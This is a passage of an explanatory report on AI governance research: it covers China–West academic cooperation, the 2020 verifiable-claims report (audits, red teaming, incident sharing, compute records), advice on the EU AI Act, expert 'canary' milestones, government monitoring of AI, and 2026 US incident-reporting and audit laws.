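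During the Cold War, they said, arms control experts helped the United States and Russia cooperate by creating a common understanding of the nuclear problem. Ecological experts similarly helped coordinate national policies to protect the ozone layer. Ó hÉigeartaigh later gave Gabbott a related example, the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept exchanging views while their governments seemed very far from trusting each other.

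In both of the paper's precedents, governments had strong reasons of their own to cooperate. Neither superpower wanted a nuclear war, and damage to the ozone layer threatened everyone. Experts can help states see and act on a common interest, but these cases don't show that experts can create one. A government that believes it has a decisive lead in AI may see no common interest.

The paper's AI example was Project Maven, a Pentagon project that explored using AI to analyse footage. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's involvement, and some resigned. Over 1,000 scholars and researchers signed an open letter in support of the employees. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract or bid for a $10 billion cloud computing contract with the Department of Defense.

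This is good evidence that experts can influence a company, particularly one that can't easily replace its staff. It is much weaker evidence that they can influence states, since Google withdrew, not the Pentagon. It also didn't test cooperation between cultures, although campaigners from Japan, China and Korea backed the employees. According to the paper, 28 countries supported a ban on autonomous weapons by 2018, after years of international campaigning, but the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed one. China backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield but not on developing them.

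### Recommendations and limits

The authors thought academics well placed to start, because two researchers can work together even if each strongly criticises the other's government. They made four recommendations:

- **Joint research agendas.** Researchers from different regions could compare what people in each hope and fear from AI, test claims about differences in values, and work out which issues need global rules.
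- **Translation.** Important papers and policy documents should be available in several languages, ideally in more than one good translation. Chinese researchers can usually read English work, but far fewer Western researchers can read Chinese.
- **Conferences that alternate between continents.** This would spread the cost of travel, stop visa rules from always excluding the same people, and bring in local organisers.
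- **Exchanges for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.** The authors knew of hardly any such programmes in AI ethics and governance.

These measures are inexpensive and sensible, but they address misunderstanding rather than conflicts of interest. The paper acknowledged that power relations and political tensions were probably significant barriers in their own right, that it had not been able to consider many of the obstacles to implementation and enforcement, and that more research on power would help show the limits of academic initiatives. It also said that Europe, North America and East Asia should not dominate AI governance, though it was mostly about those regions.

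### What the authors did next

In line with some of its own advice, the paper also came out in Chinese, and CSER announced that Yi Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh had launched a series of translations of influential papers and reports. Among the programme's related work, CFI's *Governance, ethics and responsible innovation* lists a 2020 paper by Charlotte Stix and Maas that applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy.

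CFI, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University and a network on AI and sustainable development organised another workshop on 4 December 2021, according to the International Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance's *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Yi Zeng chaired a further one on 9 December 2022, which CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) described as building on the paper. The 2022 speakers came from a wider range of countries than in 2019, including Brazil, Malaysia, Russia, South Africa and the United States.

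Both men later took more prominent roles. By April 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was co-chairing the international AI governance programme of the World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai, according to SCAI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Yi Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council and is one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025. This suggests the network had access to influential people, though not that it changed any policy.

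Detailed criticism of the paper is scarce, perhaps because few people outside the field noticed it. Gabbott, writing about three years after it appeared, called it "fairly remarkable" and said it had received surprisingly little attention beyond academia. She was sympathetic but warned that lasting agreements cannot be built on shallow accords, and that China's use of surveillance technology against minorities shows how far it is from fully honouring the Beijing principles. Fu has since sounded less hopeful than she did in 2019. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* she wrote that leading Chinese scientists broadly agreed with their foreign peers on AI safety, but that few people saw much promise in cooperation between the two countries while political tensions lasted.

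CISS, the Tsinghua centre that Fu has chaired, has nevertheless held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. The two sides have produced three reports on AI terminology, which is close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommended, although the dialogue began before their paper came out.

### US-Chinese talks in 2026

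The American and Chinese governments agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defended the idea on grounds of national interest, arguing that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

In September, China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

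On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for a dialogue on "superintelligence", which Trump and Xi were to advance at their meeting in Shenzhen later that month. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would share methods of testing advanced models. Bessent also expected them to exchange ideas on how to keep human judgement in command.

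There is no known connection between these talks and the 2020 paper, but they are relevant to its argument. An incident channel is a specific arrangement that two governments can accept without agreeing on privacy, democracy or who should lead in AI. The paper had suggested that threats to safety and security might be the easiest place to begin. The talks give less support to its claim about misunderstanding. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but in the same speech he warned both countries to have no illusions about their differences.

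## Letting outsiders check what AI developers do

Whittlestone worried about the gap in knowledge between AI developers and governments, which also affects the public. If a company publicly promises to build AI safely and fairly, outsiders have little way of telling whether it does. This also weakens agreements between rivals, because a company or government that can't check on the others has less reason to keep its own word.

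### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten ways to make developers' statements easier to check. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding and were often vague about what to do. The paper compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust the laws, institutions and technology behind an aircraft maker rather than its publicity about safety.

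The report was only partly the programme's work. AI:FAR calls it "multi-institution", and its 59 authors listed 30 affiliations. Five people led it: Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, Jasmine Wang, who did part of the work at OpenAI, and Avin and Belfield from Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh was a co-author. So were Tamay Besiroglu, Elizabeth Seger and Adrian Weller, who also listed Cambridge as an affiliation but were not in the 2021 AI:FAR team. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019, before the earliest record of the programme's name.

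The authors use "verifiable claim" to mean a statement that could turn out to be false and that people can test against evidence and argument. One example is "This system makes no more errors for women than for men on this test", whereas "We take safety seriously" is too vague. The authors wanted better evidence than developers usually gave, but did not ask for mathematical proof.

| Kind | Mechanism | How it helps |
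|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | An independent body examines private information and judges whether claims are true |
| Institutional | Red team exercises | Testers play the part of attackers to find faults |
| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Developers pay outsiders who report faults |
| Institutional | Incident sharing | Developers tell others when a system causes harm or could have done so |
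| Software | Audit trails | Logs record the steps in designing, training, testing and running a system |
| Software | Interpretability | Researchers work out why a system produces its results |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | People can train or use a model without exposing the personal data |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | A protected part of the chip shields data and models from intruders |
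| Hardware | Compute measurement | Developers report how much computing power a project used |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | University researchers can repeat companies' tests |

Most of the recommendations were modest. The one on auditing was only for a task force to study how to carry out and pay for audits. The one on measuring compute was for at least one laboratory to account for a single project in detail. A bolder recommendation was that governments substantially increase funding for academic computing power.

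### Following one claim through the checks

A company might sell hospitals a program that selects patients for extra care, and say it tested the program for racial bias and found none. The program may still be biased. Brundage and colleagues cited a study that found racial bias in a widely used health algorithm affecting millions of patients.

The company would first have to make the claim precise by stating which groups it compared, which records it used and how it measured fairness. An audit trail could then show that the test took place and which version of the program it covered. A complete trail would also show whether the company had run several tests and published only the most flattering result.

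An independent auditor could repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement. Patient records are private and the company's model is a trade secret, but encrypted computation allows the model to process a hospital's records without the company seeing them or the hospital seeing the model.

Repeating a test won't reveal faults it wasn't designed to find. A red team could look for such faults before the program went on sale, and a bounty would give outsiders a reason to look afterwards. Interpretability research might show that the program relied on something like a patient's postcode, which can stand in for race. The paper warned, however, that a clear but misleading explanation could create unjustified trust.

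The hospital would also need to know that it was running the version the auditor had tested. Remote attestation can confirm this. The computer uses a secret key, held in isolated memory, to sign a statement of which software is running. Once the program was in use, other hospitals would learn from shared incident reports about harm that the tests had missed.

An auditor can also use compute records to check whether a company had much more computing power than the audited project used and, if so, ask what the rest was for.

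All this would give the hospital good evidence that the test happened and that the result holds for this version and these groups. It would not show that the program treats every patient fairly. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but that people usually care more about the general ones.

They also thought regulation would be necessary, because a claim that can be checked may still go unchecked. Customers often choose a product for its convenience or brand. Even when someone proves a claim false, the people it harmed may lack the power to get anything changed. Most of the report's proposals depend on the developer's cooperation, which is a serious limit because a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

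Some of the technology was also immature. In one cited comparison, training a small image model on a protected part of an ordinary processor took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data, against 12.3 without protection, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. Those losses are tolerable, but companies train their largest models on specialised chips, which would need expensive new designs to provide such protection.

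### Advice on the EU's AI Act

In February 2020 the European Commission proposed making some outside checks compulsory. Its White Paper on AI called for conformity assessments of high-risk systems, meaning checks that a product meets legal requirements before anyone may sell or use it. In their response that June, Belfield and colleagues mainly urged the Commission to keep this plan, with independent testing centres doing the assessments, and not to weaken it.

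They argued that self-assessment could not make AI trustworthy. Developers are often not experts in the harm their systems could do, and small companies would struggle to build their own assessment systems. Their examples of companies whose self-assessment had failed included Volkswagen and Boeing. They also thought it made no sense for a self-driving car to face weaker requirements than the bridge it drives over.

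The submission repeated several ideas from the verifiable claims report, including audit trails and records of incidents and computing power. It opposed any "grandfather clause" exempting systems already in use. It also called for the rules to cover companies that supply general-purpose components to others, because the component might be the part that needs testing.

The Washington think tank ITIF took the opposite view in its *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission’s White Paper* (2020). It expected a restrictive assessment system to weaken Europe further in an AI race it was already losing to the United States and China. Belfield and colleagues predicted that the rules would create a more level playing field for European companies and shape standards worldwide. Neither side could test its forecast because the law did not yet exist.

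The Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. In their comment of 4 May, Whittlestone and colleagues supported its approach of matching the rules to the level of risk, but thought the levels needed more work. Some high-risk categories, such as employment, were broad enough to cover harmless office software, while automated trading, political advertising on social networks and cybersecurity were missing. They also thought harm to society as a whole, such as growing polarisation, deserved more attention. They welcomed experiments with different assessment methods as long as companies could not simply "mark their own work".

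That August, Clarke and colleagues also pointed out that when a company adapted a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 for medical or legal use, the draft did not make clear whether that company or the model's original developer had to meet the requirements. They also feared that industry would shape the technical specifications to suit itself. For example, a company whose digital health adviser was less accurate for one group of people might lobby for a measure of fairness that hid the problem, and even an honest auditor would then pass the product.

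The final Act, published in July 2024, kept the risk levels and the conformity assessments. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Council and Parliament also added a chapter on general-purpose models. Clarke and colleagues had raised this subject, though no known source credits them with the change.

The Cambridge researchers largely did not get their main request. Article 43 of the 2024 text lets the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that already needed an external check. Article 111 exempts many systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, which is much like the kind of grandfather clause the researchers had opposed. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and their providers to report serious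 incidents, which is closer to what the researchers wanted.

Even these requirements are not yet in force for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

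Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said that Brussels had only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who shares the Cambridge researchers' view would instead object that the delay frees companies, until the end of 2027, from even the self-assessment that the researchers thought inadequate.

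### Early warnings from experts' milestones

Lawmakers must notice a risk before they can write rules for it, and *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a way to notice risks sooner. The name refers to the canaries that warned coal miners of bad air. Cremer, who was at Oxford, and Whittlestone based the proposal on their prize-winning 2020 workshop paper.

Their method starts with an event that people want warning of. Experts list the milestones AI would have to pass before the event could happen, then link them in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. A milestone counts as a canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck, the only route to something important.

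One of Cremer and Whittlestone's examples was the use of AI to manipulate voters. They suggested asking people who run online political campaigns what was holding them back. A likely answer was that social media bots were poor at conversation, so people noticed they were talking to a machine and left. Language experts would then map advances that could make bots more convincing, and the group would pick out the canaries. Regulators could watch those areas of research, and citizens could debate the technology before anyone used it on them. Cremer and Whittlestone did not run the exercise.

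AI has since passed the language milestone in this example. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and its successors can hold long, fluent conversations on almost any subject. This doesn't mean that elections are now easy to manipulate, because nobody interviewed campaign managers, who might have named other obstacles.

Cremer and Whittlestone's second example was high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the main abilities needed for economically relevant work. They took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts about the limits of machine learning, then drew the arrows themselves. One of their three canaries was the ability to form abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and recombine. They thought mathematical reasoning and other abilities depended on it.

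AI has clearly reached the mathematical milestone. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students write proofs. Either AI passed the canary on the way, or the arrow was wrong. It is hard to tell which, because the paper gave no test for deciding when a system has such representations, and without a test the canary is of little use to regulators as a warning sign.

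The authors also acknowledged that their map was uncertain and that a canary helps only if enough time passes between the warning and the event. A good map might even speed up the research it was meant to monitor, because scientists could use it to decide what to work on next. The authors still preferred an imperfect map to the private guesses people would otherwise rely on, and thought a false alarm usually did less harm than a missed warning.

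### Governments as monitors

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should do much of this monitoring themselves. They wrote that governments track inflation and road traffic continuously but learn about AI by consulting experts occasionally, which they considered too slow. Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, had also co-written the verifiable claims report.

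Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. Their main example was facial recognition. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities. Both were occasional audits, although companies update their products all the time. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test such systems continuously, which would also show whether a product that had once complied with the law still did.

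They suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as national records of harm caused by AI, competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, and studies of who controls the talent, data and computing power. Governments could hire outside researchers for some of the work but should set the goals and keep the core data. Otherwise, the two authors predicted, private companies would fund measurement schemes that served their commercial interests, and officials caught by surprise would make hurried, ill-informed laws.

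Their proposal was deliberately unintrusive, with governments testing what was on the market and seeking no more access than an ordinary customer has. This made the idea easier for companies to accept, but a government working this way learns little about models that developers have not released.

### Reporting, audits and testing in 2026

American states have begun to close part of that gap by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give the largest developers 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). No known source credits AI:FAR with either law.

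Brundage and colleagues had instead imagined a voluntary scheme in which a neutral body removed companies' names from incident reports so that the whole industry could learn from them. Compulsory reporting is better for oversight, because a company can't lawfully keep quiet about an embarrassing failure, but a shared database may be better for preventing future accidents. Clarke and colleagues had suggested combining the two by building an anonymised European database from the reports that the AI Act would require.

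Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will have to deal with the problems that Brundage and colleagues listed when they asked for a task force on audits in 2020, including trade secrets and the lack of established methods. A company with a weak safety framework could pass if auditors check only whether it followed that framework.

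Outsiders already test released models routinely, since anyone with ordinary access can measure a narrow property such as how often a model gets facts wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests what models can do, much as Whittlestone and Clark wanted. It has examined some models before release, which is more access than they asked for, but only with the developers' agreement.

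In August 2026, *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, still called for basic transparency. Citing later work by Belfield, it proposed requiring developers to report incidents, their hardware stocks and their models' capabilities to governments. It warned that without such reports, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.
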